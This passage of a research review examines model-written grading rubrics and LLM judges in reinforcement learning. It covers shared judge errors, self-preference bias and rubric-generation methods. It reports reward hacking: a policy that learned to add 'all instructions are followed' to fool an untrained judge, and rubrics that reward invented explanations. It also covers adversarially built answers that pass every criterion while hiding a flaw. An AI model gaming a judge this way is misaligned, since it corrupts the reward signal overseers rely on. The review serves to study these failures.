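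One of the science questions in the same project asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and how "immulcifiers" could affect solubility. That word doesn't exist, and the question's writer probably meant emulsifiers, which help liquids such as oil and water mix.

The reference answer says only that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. But o3-mini, which wrote the rubric, added a criterion that the answer should explain how immulcifiers could change solubility and give an example. It labelled this criterion Important and gave it a weight of 4 out of 5.

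With the weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training, the seven criteria total 5.3 and this one counts for 0.7. An answer that invents an explanation of immulcifiers and meets the other six criteria would score 1.00. An answer that meets the same six but only says the word doesn't exist, without explaining it, would score 4.6 / 5.3, or 0.87. If both appeared in the same group, GRPO would favour the answer with the invented explanation.

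o3-mini did notice another problem with the question, which also asks about Ksp, a constant for how far a salt dissolves. The rubric warns against applying it directly to boric acid, which is not a salt. So the model questioned one assumption and accepted the other, much as the rubric for the SQL converter accepted an impossible demand.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, then only has to check whether the answer explains immulcifiers. It might well accept a confident, made-up explanation, but the paper doesn't report the judge's verdicts, so the example shows only that the rubric writer made an error.

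### Do different models choose the same wrong answers?

Language models from different companies agree on wrong answers far more often than they would by chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a set of 349 models, the rate was 42.3%, against 12.7% for random choices.

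Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. The questions may explain some of this overlap, since a tempting wrong option attracts people too.

Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models, using each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked wrong answers as right when those answers matched their own. Most judges in rubric training are stronger than the model being trained, so they could overrate it in the same way, at least on criteria that depend on the judge's own knowledge.

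*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger pattern in a specialised field. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Recent judges' errors are also highly correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better answer in 400 preference pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula above gives a similar result. Two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in 0.6% of cases if their errors were independent, and in 4.8%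 with a correlation of 0.56.

### Does a rubric make judges err differently?

These studies mostly used multiple-choice questions or overall preferences, so a rubric might have kept the judges from making the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested judges with rubrics on material that people had already rated. One judge was Jev, a model that returns probabilities for the permitted verdicts instead of text. The others were fast, inexpensive models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek.

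The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven collections and checked how the three language models had graded the same cases. Of the models' 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For a second model of Jev's type, Perplexity's Decider, the share was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of these errors.

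The seven collections used graded scales, and some of the judges' apparent errors may reflect conventions that the human raters followed but the criteria didn't mention. In the collections with several raters per case, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on cases where the raters disagreed. HealthBench's yes/no criteria leave less room for such conventions, but the language models still repeated 44.4% of the Decider's confident errors there, well above the expected 24.8%.

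### Do judges favour their own answers?

A judge that is the same model as the policy, or a closely related one, may also accept the policy's mistakes more readily than other models' mistakes. The project that trained a model to write research plans faced this risk because its judge was a frozen copy of the policy.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured how much judges favor their own answers, using criteria that a program can check. The criteria came from IFEval's instructions, such as "no commas", and from 5,685 tests for 177 programming problems in LiveCodeBench. Twelve models answered prompts and graded their own and one another's answers. The researchers counted how often each judge passed a criterion that the answer had failed, then divided its rate for its own answers by its average rate for models from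 other families. If a judge wrongly passes 10% of the failed criteria in its own answers and 5% in the others', the ratio is 2.

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's ratio was 20.15, GPT-oss-120B's was 5.97 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 1.78. Qwen3-235B didn't favour itself, with a ratio of 0.83. Despite its high ratio, GPT-5 was correct in 97% of its verdicts on the programming tests. Its rare mistakes were heavily concentrated on its own code.

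A strong model may appear to prefer its own answers because its bugs are harder to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how often all twelve judges graded them correctly. GPT-5's ratio fell but stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, so difficulty probably explains only part of the effect. Another part probably comes from a model misunderstanding a problem when it writes the code and misunderstanding it again when it grades.

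The results on IFEval were much weaker. Eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. A judge can easily check whether an answer contains a comma, but may have to work through the problem again to judge a program against a test.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model was then given a rubric and ranked all eight answers to each question, with authorship hidden. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. On a sample of 100 questions ranked without the rubric, the average was 1.26 places, so the rubric made almost no difference. However, it had only five general headings, such as accuracy and completeness, and the judges' rankings didn't have to follow it. A detailed list for each question might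 have constrained them more.

### A study that found no self-preference

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found no sign of self-preference on its 24 exam questions. As a judge, GPT-5.6 Luna gave its own answers 0.874 of full marks on average and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. Claude Sonnet 5 gave GPT-5.6 Luna's answers 0.861 and its own 0.864. Both judges scored Claude's answers slightly higher, GPT-5.6 Luna by the larger margin.

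The difference may arise because 16 of the 24 questions had official answers, and a judge with an answer key has less need to rely on its own beliefs. Grading became unreliable when the researchers removed the key, but they don't report whether self-preference also appeared, which would have tested this explanation.

The study also compared average marks, which can hide a bias on the few criteria an answer fails. Suppose every answer fails 10% of its criteria, and a judge wrongly passes 6% of the criteria its own answers fail but only 1% of those another model's answers fail. The measure used by Pombal and colleagues would give a ratio of 6, but the bias would raise the judge's own average mark by only 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005, relative to the other model's. That would be hard to detect with 24 questions. The answers in this study were also good, so a lenient judge could raise their marks only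 slightly.

Ansari and colleagues show that whether a judge appears to favor its own answers can depend on the measure used. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher. It seems to have scored answers strictly in general, so comparing raw scores would have made it look biased against itself.

These results suggest that self-preference is a smaller risk in rubric training when each criterion contains the fact to look for, as criteria made from a reference answer usually do.

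### The wording of a criterion affects the verdict

The rubric writer's wording can also influence the judge. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a small classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of HealthBench criteria, without the question or the answer. The classifier did better than chance, with scores above 0.8 in some set-ups.

That isn't necessarily a fault in the judge, because most answers fail a criterion that demands an exact dose and meet one that asks for a polite tone, so anyone could predict many verdicts from the criteria. To test the judge more directly, the researchers had another model write two answers for each of 493 criteria, one intended to meet the criterion and one intended to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of cases. When the researchers instead kept the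 answer and reversed the meaning of the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's.

Some of the constructed answers may not have worked as intended, despite a manual check, and stronger judges would presumably do better. Physicians wrote the original criteria, so the problem isn't specific to model-written rubrics. A model-written rubric could make it worse if the model that writes it often uses phrases that the judge tends to approve regardless of the answer, but the study didn't test this.

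### How much does a mixed panel help?

One remedy is to replace the single judge with a panel of models from several families that decides by majority vote. Pombal and colleagues tried this with models from Google, Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic. On LiveCodeBench, the panel's ratio for GPT-5's answers was 4.18, compared with 20.15 when GPT-5 judged them itself. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, the ratio fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, where the bias was already small, no individual reduction was clear.

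The panel couldn't remove the errors its judges shared. On tests that all twelve models' programs had failed, the judges still agreed with one another more than expected by chance. The correct verdict on each of these tests was "fail", so the extra agreement must have come from judges wrongly passing the same tests.

A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra judges:

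effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Hossain and colleagues made ten judges from five open models with two prompts each and measured an average correlation of 0.206. Their ten judges therefore provided about as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5 independent ones.

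Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an even lower number of effective votes for a panel of nine judges from seven families. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. With a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced this to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same sentences. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

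In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, adding five small open models to a panel of six leading judge models raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.88 to 3.83, because the small models made different mistakes. But they also made more mistakes, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, less than the 93.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached on their own.

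A panel also multiplies the compute needed for judging and does little about criteria missing from the rubric. Merging rubrics from several writer models could supply those criteria, but only if the models leave out different ones.

### Do writers and judges overlook the same things?

The studies above show that models share errors when they answer questions and when they grade. It is plausible to infer that a rubric writer and a judge also share omissions, but writing a criterion and applying it are different tasks. A model may not think of a warning when it writes a rubric but still notice when an answer lacks it. In Rezaei and colleagues' experiments, o3-mini found useful new criteria once it saw the policy's answers, so an omission from the rubric doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

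The correlation of 0.5 in the first example is therefore only an illustration. Researchers could measure the real figure with pairs of answers like those of Farrow and colleagues, in which one copy contains a serious error that clinicians have confirmed:

1. Models from several families write a rubric for each question without seeing the answers, and clinicians check whether any criterion would catch the error.
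2. The same models grade both answers without a rubric, and the researchers record whether each model gives the faulty copy a lower mark.
3. The researchers calculate how often the writer's omissions coincide with the judge's misses, for the same model, for two models from one family and for models from different families.

Some errors are hard for anyone to avoid, so even unrelated models' errors would be correlated. The important comparison is therefore between pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families. If the correlation is about the same for both, choosing a judge from another family won't help much.

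A training experiment could then show whether the overlap affects the policy. Researchers could take one writer and one judge from each of two model families, A and B, and train the same policy several times on each of the four writer-judge combinations. Clinicians would count serious errors in the trained policies' answers, because a model grader might miss the same errors again. If family A simply had the better writer, policies trained on its rubrics would make fewer errors with either judge. If shared omissions matter, policies trained with a writer and judge from the same family should make more errors on average than those trained with a mixed pair.

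### Would expert-written rubrics solve the problem?

A model judge can favor its own answers even when experts write the rubric. When Pombal and colleagues had models grade answers with HealthBench's physician-written criteria, GPT-5 gave its own answers a relative bonus of about 4.6 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, gave its own nearly 11. These figures are approximate because the study measured bias against the majority vote of five other judges or closely related models, rather than doctors' verdicts. The bias was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy.

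Experts share habits too. The physicians' rubrics that Farrow and colleagues tested often missed wrong doses, perhaps because physicians take a correct dose for granted when they list what a good answer should contain. If so, a second physician might leave out the same criterion.

People may still share fewer errors than models do. Kohli estimates that panels of ten crowd workers were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the sentence task, about twice as many as the nine models. But the majority vote of 100 such workers defined the correct answers, so a mistake that most of them shared counted as correct. This makes people look more independent than they are. The estimate also comes from crowd workers rather than physicians.

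For training, it matters most whether the judge overlooks the same things the expert left out of the rubric. Adding physicians to the proposed experiment as a third group of writers would show whether a model judge is more likely to catch what a physician forgot than what another model forgot.

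## Can better generation methods replace the expert?

Most of the poor results for model-written rubrics come from the simplest method, in which a model reads the question and lists criteria. In 2026, several research groups tried to improve on this method without asking experts to write any criteria.

Papers on better generation methods largely agree on what goes wrong when a model writes a rubric. A model that sees only the question tends to describe any good answer, with items about clarity or completeness, but training needs criteria that some of the policy's answers meet and others fail. *Support Vector Rubrics* attributes the problem to this mismatch rather than a lack of ability, because the same models judge well once they have suitable criteria.

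Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* that rubrics generated with a plain prompt can make a judge less accurate. On 350 difficult pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a benchmark for model judges, GPT-4o picked the better answer 55.6% of the time without a rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with rubrics it had written from the question alone. Ties may explain why accuracy fell below 50%, rather than rubrics that favoured the worse answers. Generic criteria produce many ties, which would lower accuracy if they counted as misses.

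### Splitting broad criteria

Shen and colleagues' method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), looks for criteria that too many answers meet and splits them:

1. GPT-4o reads the question and eight sample answers, four of its own and four from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and writes a first rubric.
2. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model writes two narrower ones.
3. A filter discards any criterion that favours the answers of a weak model, Llama3-8B, over GPT-4o's. Another discards criteria that repeat or contradict existing ones.
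4. The process repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.

On JudgeBench the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. But overlapping criteria add less information than their number suggests. Suppose all criteria are equally informative and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Shen and colleagues show that the chance of favouring the wrong answer is then at most

exp(−(μ² / 2σ²) × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ))

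where m is the number of criteria, μ is how strongly each one points to the better answer, and σ² is the noise in its verdicts. The last factor is the formula for the effective votes of a panel of judges. With ρ = 0.2, 7 criteria are worth 3.2 independent ones and 20 are worth 4.2, and no number of criteria can be worth more than 5. The bound also assumes that every criterion points the right way, which is the hard part.

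RRD reduces double counting, but doesn't eliminate it, by setting the weights to Σ^(−1/2)**1**, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores and **1** is a list of ones. Suppose a rubric for the boiler email has two near-duplicate criteria about times for a plumber, whose scores have a correlation of 0.8, and an unrelated criterion about tone, all with the same variance. With equal weights, the two plumber criteria together count twice as much as tone. RRD's relative weights are 1/√1.8, or about 0.75, for each plumber criterion and 1 for tone, so the pair counts 1.5 times as much. If the two were exact copies, they would still count 1.4 times as much.

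| Rubric | GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9 |
| Written from the question and sample answers | 66.8 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 |
| RRD, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3 |

Showing GPT-4o sample answers before it wrote the rubric helped far more than the splitting, filtering and weighting that followed. RRD reached 72.4% when the samples all came from Gemini but only 62.3% when they all came from GPT-4o. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from showing GPT-4o another strong model's answers, which help it as a reference answer would.

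Shen and colleagues also trained two small models on 4,000 WildChat requests. With RRD, the reward rose by up to 160% during training, compared with 10–20% for other rubrics. These percentages aren't comparable, because each policy was scored on its own rubrics, and a rubric whose criteria few answers meet leaves more room to improve. Scores on separate tests are more informative. With RRD, Qwen3-4B rose from 77.9 to 82.8 on BiGGen Bench, a general benchmark with criteria for each question. It reached 79.2 with rubrics written from sample answers but not refined. On HealthBench Hard, it rose from 55.9 to 61.7 with RRD and to 59.3 with the unrefined rubrics.

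### When splitting goes too far

One user asked for the shortest possible email selling a service that speeds up websites. The first rubric had seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words. RRD expanded it to 30, including criteria that reward an analogy, a case study, industry statistics, a metaphor and details of the technical tools. An email that met most of them would be long. RRD also dropped the word limit, leaving only a vague criterion about concise language.

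Another question was how many apples are left if there are 10 today and someone ate one yesterday. Refinement added two criteria to the rubric that reward storytelling. Presumably most of the sample answers already gave the correct number, 10, so the model had to find some other difference between them, and such a difference may have nothing to do with quality.

RRD also did less well when others tested it. *Support Vector Rubrics*, which promotes a rival method, rebuilt RRD from its description and ran it on the deliberately difficult pairs in RubricBench. The rebuilt version picked the preferred answer 57.6% of the time, compared with 59.0% for rubrics that the same judge wrote from the question alone. Building the RRD rubrics took 273,232 verdicts, or 238 per question. At that rate, 20,000 questions would need about 4.8 million verdicts, which would cost roughly $600 to $11,000 at the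 judging prices given earlier. That is more than $400 but still a small fraction of the $590,000 for clinicians.

### Merging rubrics from several models

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses several strong models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, to write rubrics for about 110,000 questions in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following. Each model is given a sample answer and a set of principles for writing its rubric. A model then merges the rubrics, removing repetition and resolving conflicts. Finally, it uses two of the highest-scoring answers to add criteria that distinguish exceptional answers from excellent ones. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a requirement to handle unusual inputs efficiently.

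The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on medical rubrics from each stage:

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.8 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5.1 with a plain prompt | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With a sample answer and principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Merged from several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| Sharpened on strong answers | 66.2 | 79.5 |

Every stage helped, but the plain prompt alone accounted for 38.1 of the 43.4 points gained on HealthBench. The starting model had not learned to act as an assistant, so it could learn a lot from almost any sensible rubric. The later stages might matter more for a model that already has basic assistant skills.

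Li and colleagues also generated new rubrics for the medical questions used by Gunjal and colleagues. Training with the new rubrics gave a HealthBench score of 62.1, compared with 47.7 for the original rubrics. GPT-4o wrote the originals, so much of the difference could come from using newer models to write the new ones.

Their best model scored 69.3, above the 67.2 published for GPT-5. Before the reinforcement learning, it had also learned from GPT-5.1 answers that scored well on the rubrics. Training with automatic rubrics can therefore help a small model do very well on physicians' criteria, but the model may not give safer advice than GPT-5, because the physicians' rubrics often miss serious errors such as wrong doses.

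When Li and colleagues included penalties for bad content in the training reward, the HealthBench score fell from 66.2 to 63.2. They attribute the drop to the judge, which is less accurate on negative criteria, and use only positive ones.

### Learning criteria from people's choices

*Support Vector Rubrics* uses a bank of 1,024 reusable criteria instead of a new rubric for each question. The researchers built the bank by giving GPT-OSS-120B pairs of answers from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people had chosen the better answer. For each pair, the model proposed criteria that the preferred answer met better than the rejected one. This resembles the contrastive method of OpenRubrics, but here the researchers also use the pairs to learn which criteria to use and how much each should count.

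A small network selects criteria based on the words in the question. The score for answer A against answer B is

F = Σ αᵢwᵢzᵢ

where αᵢ is how relevant criterion i is to the question, wᵢ is its general importance, and zᵢ is the judge's verdict. If only A passes, zᵢ is 1, and if only B passes, it is −1. The judge also names the better answer on each criterion, which adds or subtracts 0.25.

Suppose A is correct but plain, and B is wrong but well organised and friendly. The correctness criterion gives 1.25, and two style criteria give −1.25 each. With equal weights, B wins. If αᵢwᵢ is 0.8 for correctness and 0.1 for each style criterion, F is 1.0 − 0.125 − 0.125 = 0.75, so A wins.

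Training adjusts the selector and the weights so that F is positive when A is the answer people preferred. The researchers then collect the pairs that the system gets wrong or barely gets right, and have a model write more answers that look plausible but are worse. These hard cases supply new criteria. In a support vector machine, a method for sorting data into two classes, the borderline cases likewise determine the boundary, hence the name.

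With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the results on RubricBench were:

| Kind of request | Judge's own rubrics (%) | Learned bank (%) | Human rubrics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 54.7 | 81.8 | 80.6 |
| Instruction following | 69.4 | 85.5 | 85.5 |
| Science and maths | 64.4 | 82.4 | 83.6 |
| Coding | 59.0 | 83.4 | 86.4 |
| Safety | 48.8 | 83.8 | 92.5 |
| All | 59.0 | 82.8 | 83.1 |

The bank reduced the gap with human rubrics from 24.1 points to 0.3. It also worked with four other judges, with scores between 77.4% and 82.4%.

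However, HelpSteer3 is one of the three collections that RubricBench's pairs come from. The researchers removed the 4.86% of training examples that shared a 13-word sequence with a test. That should prevent the system from memorising answers, but the remaining pairs still reflect the same kinds of request and the same annotators' tastes. Across three other benchmarks, the bank averaged 87.2% and the judge without a rubric 87.0%. The researchers suggest that these easier benchmarks leave little room for improvement. The overlap with RubricBench's sources could also help explain the larger gain on that benchmark.

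Other details suggest that the bank contains less knowledge than its score implies. Using only the top criterion for each question gave 81.5%, while weighting the six selected criteria equally gave 64.3%. In about 45,700 selections on RubricBench, the selector picked the bank's 27 science and maths criteria twice and its 159 coding criteria 32 times, although those subjects make up almost half the benchmark. Perhaps a general criterion, such as sticking to what the user asked for, is often enough to identify the padded answers that make RubricBench difficult. But it wouldn't help a judge decide whether a drug dose is safe.

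Only 33 of the criteria concern safety, because HelpSteer3 has few examples of refusals. On two other benchmarks, the judge did worse on safety questions with the bank than with no rubric, scoring 82.8% instead of 91.4% on one and 72.4% instead of 83.3% on the other.

The bank also lacks some criteria that seem obvious to people. When one user asked for a polished self-introduction, the bank ranked a neat list of suggestions above the revised text, which the human rubric required. When another user pasted 29 numbers without explaining them, the bank ranked a confident calculation above a clarifying question. Still, the bank was right on 152 pairs that the human rubrics got wrong, and the reverse was true for 155, so the two could complement each other.

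The researchers didn't train a policy with the bank, so its effect on training is unknown.

### Drafting, adding and pruning

The newest of these methods is Rubricon, which Tkachenko and colleagues published in October 2026. In their experiments, GPT-5.1 drafts five rubrics for a question, and the method keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then adds criteria in four ways:

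- It takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts.
- It checks that the rubric covers every explicit demand in the question.
- It has the model write deliberately bad answers, and turns any flaws that the rubric misses into criteria.
- It has the model write an answer that meets the whole rubric, and asks what a reader would still need.

Finally, it removes criteria that an evasive or weak answer could meet, and those that favour the weak model. The last test uses the strong–weak edge:

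edge = strong model's pass rate − weak model's pass rate

Tkachenko and colleagues take five answers from GPT-5.1 and three from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and judge each one three times. The strong model therefore gets 15 verdicts per criterion and the weak model 9. A criterion with an edge below −0.10 is dropped. The verdicts below are invented for the user who asked what 120,000 would become in 30 years without giving an interest rate:

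| Criterion | Strong model passes | Weak model passes | Edge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows how the deposit grows over time | 15 of 15 | 6 of 9 | +0.33 | Kept |
| Answers in a single sentence | 3 of 15 | 6 of 9 | −0.47 | Removed |
| Points out that the interest rate is missing | 3 of 15 | 3 of 9 | −0.13 | Removed |

The test rightly removes the criterion about a single sentence. But because the stronger model was more likely to guess, the test also removes the criterion about the interest rate, which is essential in the human rubric.

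Eight answers are also very few for such a strict cut-off. Suppose the strong model meets a criterion in 60% of its answers, the weak model meets it in 50%, and the judge is consistent. The measured edge would still fall below −0.10 about 27% of the time, so the method would often discard a criterion that correctly ranks the strong model higher.

Even so, Rubricon's scores agreed with the experts' more closely than the alternatives' did. Their average rank correlation with the experts' scores was 0.428 across four collections with expert-written rubrics, compared with 0.393 for RRD. Without a second expert's rubrics for the same questions, it is hard to say how close 0.428 is to the best achievable result.

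Choosing the best of the five drafts barely helped, raising the correlation from 0.359 to 0.364. The deliberately bad answers gave the largest single improvement, from 0.362 to 0.388. Merging all five drafts gave a correlation of 0.402 but used about 103 criteria per question, compared with 32 for Rubricon.

On RubricBench, Rubricon picked the preferred answer in 59.8% of the pairs with clearly different scores. An AI agent that could use any method to build its rubrics scored 59.3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

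The pruning step may be riskier in training than in evaluation. One HealthBench user asked whether over-the-counter medicine was enough for a friend whose throat had swollen after eating peanuts. Rubricon removed criteria that told answers not to say the friend could be treated safely at home and not to give advice that could increase the danger, because weak answers also met them. After pruning, the rubric's correlation with the physicians' rubric for this question was 0.93, up from 0.61 for the first draft. But the removed criteria can act as safeguards if the policy gets worse during training. Other criteria, such as one requiring advice to call emergency services, would still provide some protection.

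Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench questions with each kind of rubric and tested it on 500 others. The policy trained with Rubricon scored 0.7392 on the physicians' criteria and the one trained with RRD scored 0.7077, a difference of 0.0315. The 95% confidence interval, 0.021 to 0.043, accounts for the choice of test questions but not for differences between training runs. When two other models were used as the final judge, Rubricon's lead was 0.027 with one and 0.035 with the other.

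The paper reports no score for a policy trained on the physicians' rubrics, although every question had a physician-written rubric and the researchers used these rubrics in early training runs to choose their settings. Publishing the score of such a run would have shown whether Rubricon can match physicians, not only whether it beats another automatic method.

The Rubricon paper calls the method's rubrics "far from perfect" and recommends that experts always review and improve them, so it doesn't present Rubricon as a replacement for experts. The researchers' employer, Handshake AI, works in this business and may have an interest in that advice, but the advice is consistent with the paper's results.

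### Testing a rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for ways to hack the reward before training starts. A model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious flaw, such as an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. If another model confirms the flaw, a third revises the rubric, and the revision counts only if the flawed answer now loses points. This continues for up to seven rounds.

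On nine sets of preference pairs, these rubrics averaged 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best alternative and 70.1% for a plain prompt. The average fell to 71.7% when the model only described possible flaws instead of writing out the flawed answer.

The researchers then trained three small Qwen models on 2,000 WildChat requests. Rubric Armor came first in 13 of 15 comparisons with other automatic rubrics. It raised the smallest model's length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 15.6 to 24.3, compared with 18.2 for a plain prompt and 22.8 for the next best method. For the strongest model, it beat the next best method by only 0.3 points on that measure.

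*Rubrics on Trial*, also by Yang and colleagues, tests whether each new criterion is needed. A model writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits it to violate the criterion. If the edit makes the answer worse, that might only mean it removed something useful. So the model also writes the best answer it can that violates the criterion, then edits that one to comply. The criterion stays only if the version that complies is better in both pairs.

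In one example, the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and a proposed criterion requires at least two separate steps of reasoning. Removing both steps from a good answer leaves only "29", which looks worse. But another good answer gives only one step, that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. The method rejects the criterion because adding a second step doesn't improve this answer. The paper reports that policies trained on the resulting rubrics also perform better.

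### What people still provide

None of these methods needs an expert to write criteria, but some still depend on human judgement:

| Method | Human input | How it decides whether to keep a criterion |
|---|---|---|
| RRD | None for individual questions | A weaker model's answers must not do better on it |
| RubricHub | General principles for writing rubrics | Models merge the lists and add to them |
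| Support Vector Rubrics | Tens of thousands of choices between answers | It helps predict people's choices |
| Rubricon | Expert answers or reasoning, where available | The strong–weak edge and a model's assessment |
| Rubric Armor | None for individual questions | Models check that it catches a flaw and preserves valid criteria |
| Rubrics on Trial | None for individual questions | A model prefers the answers that meet it |

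Support Vector Rubrics uses human choices that let people overrule the models. In its tests on HealthBench, Rubricon received an expert-written answer to every question, as did RRD when Tkachenko and colleagues ran it.

Comparing strong and weak models can reveal mistakes that weak models make more often, but not mistakes that both always make, because a criterion against those would have an edge of zero. If the strong model makes a mistake more often, the criterion against it would have a negative edge. For example, a stronger model might invent a detailed explanation of the made-up word "immulcifiers" where a weaker one says nothing about it. A criterion demanding that explanation would then get a positive edge.

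Shen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and warn that people may prefer more caution, brevity or uncertainty than a stronger model shows, or may want a refusal where the model complies. For questions where preferences differ in this way, they recommend switching the filter off or checking against several strong models. Checking against several models would help with the quirks of any one model, but less with the errors that Kim and colleagues found accurate models share.

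Methods in which models write and criticise answers are more likely to catch a mistake that a strong model makes only some of the time, because the model may detect in one answer an error it made in another. If every model involved treats the same wrong dose as safe, none will confirm that it is a flaw. Correcting the rubric then requires information from outside the models, such as a drug label or a pharmacist's objection.

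## How much does a small amount of expert work add?

Experts can supply that outside information without writing a rubric for every question. They can write some rubrics for a model to imitate, list general criteria for it to adapt, or correct its drafts. Few experiments on these methods train a policy, so most of the measured gains are in how closely the model's rubrics match an expert's.

### Training a rubric writer on expert examples

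*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues at Meta, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,645 conversations that tests how well models follow complicated instructions. Annotators from the data company Surge wrote the requests and kept only those that a model did not fully follow. Each request's writer then wrote a rubric of up to 20 criteria for it, which should keep the rubric close to what the writer meant. Others reviewed the rubric over several rounds.

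The benchmark rubrics are only for testing, so the researchers collected "thousands" of other rubrics from Surge's experts and fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick to write similar ones. On requests it hadn't seen, the fine-tuned model's F1 against the experts' criteria was 0.790, compared with 0.639 before fine-tuning. It then wrote the rubrics for reinforcement learning.

This amount of expert work is small only compared with labelling every training prompt. At the clinicians' rate of 17.7 minutes per rubric, even 2,000 rubrics would take 590 hours, although rubrics about instructions are probably quicker to write than medical ones.

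The policy, another copy of Llama 4 Maverick, gained 6.7 points on AdvancedIF, going from 51.4% to 58.1% of answers meeting every criterion. It gained 2.9 points on MultiChallenge and 0.1 points on IFEval, two other instruction benchmarks.

Every run used the fine-tuned rubric writer, so the share of the gain that came from the better rubrics is unknown. A run with rubrics from the original Llama 4 Maverick would have shown that share.

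Experts also helped train the judge by deciding whether answers met each criterion and explaining why. The judge learned from about 19,000 prompts in two stages, and its F1 against human verdicts rose from 0.515 to 0.728. With the untrained judge, the policy learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers. He and colleagues don't report the policy's score with that judge, so the judge's share of the gain is unknown too.

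The only part they measured is how the reward combines the verdicts. Their standard reward is 1 if an answer meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. When they rewarded the share of criteria met instead, the policy scored only 53.6%, so 4.5 of the 6.7 points depended on this choice. The all-or-nothing reward had an advantage, since the benchmark also counts only perfect answers. (A mixture of the two rewards supposedly scored 55.7%, but the three category scores printed for it average 52.8%.)

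### Retrieving rubrics for similar questions

*RubricRAG* uses expert rubrics without training the writer. For each new question, a search finds the 20 most similar HealthBench questions in a separate pool. Qwen3-14B sees those questions with their physician-written rubrics and then writes its own. The table compares this with other methods on 300 HealthBench questions:

| How Qwen3-14B wrote the rubric | Similarity to physicians' criteria (F1) | Agreement with physicians' scores |
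|---|---|---|
| From the question alone | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| With 20 random examples | 0.548 | 0.466 |
| After fine-tuning on physicians' rubrics | 0.481 | 0.457 |
| After GRPO | 0.551 | 0.331 |
| With 20 similar examples | 0.558 | 0.495 |
| With 20 similar examples, without reasoning first | 0.567 | 0.545 |

The last column is a rank correlation. Retrieval did best on both measures, but only part of its lead came from finding similar questions. Random examples raised agreement by 0.040, choosing similar ones added 0.029, and switching off the model's reasoning added 0.050. The paper doesn't report a result for random examples with reasoning off, which might have come much closer to retrieval.

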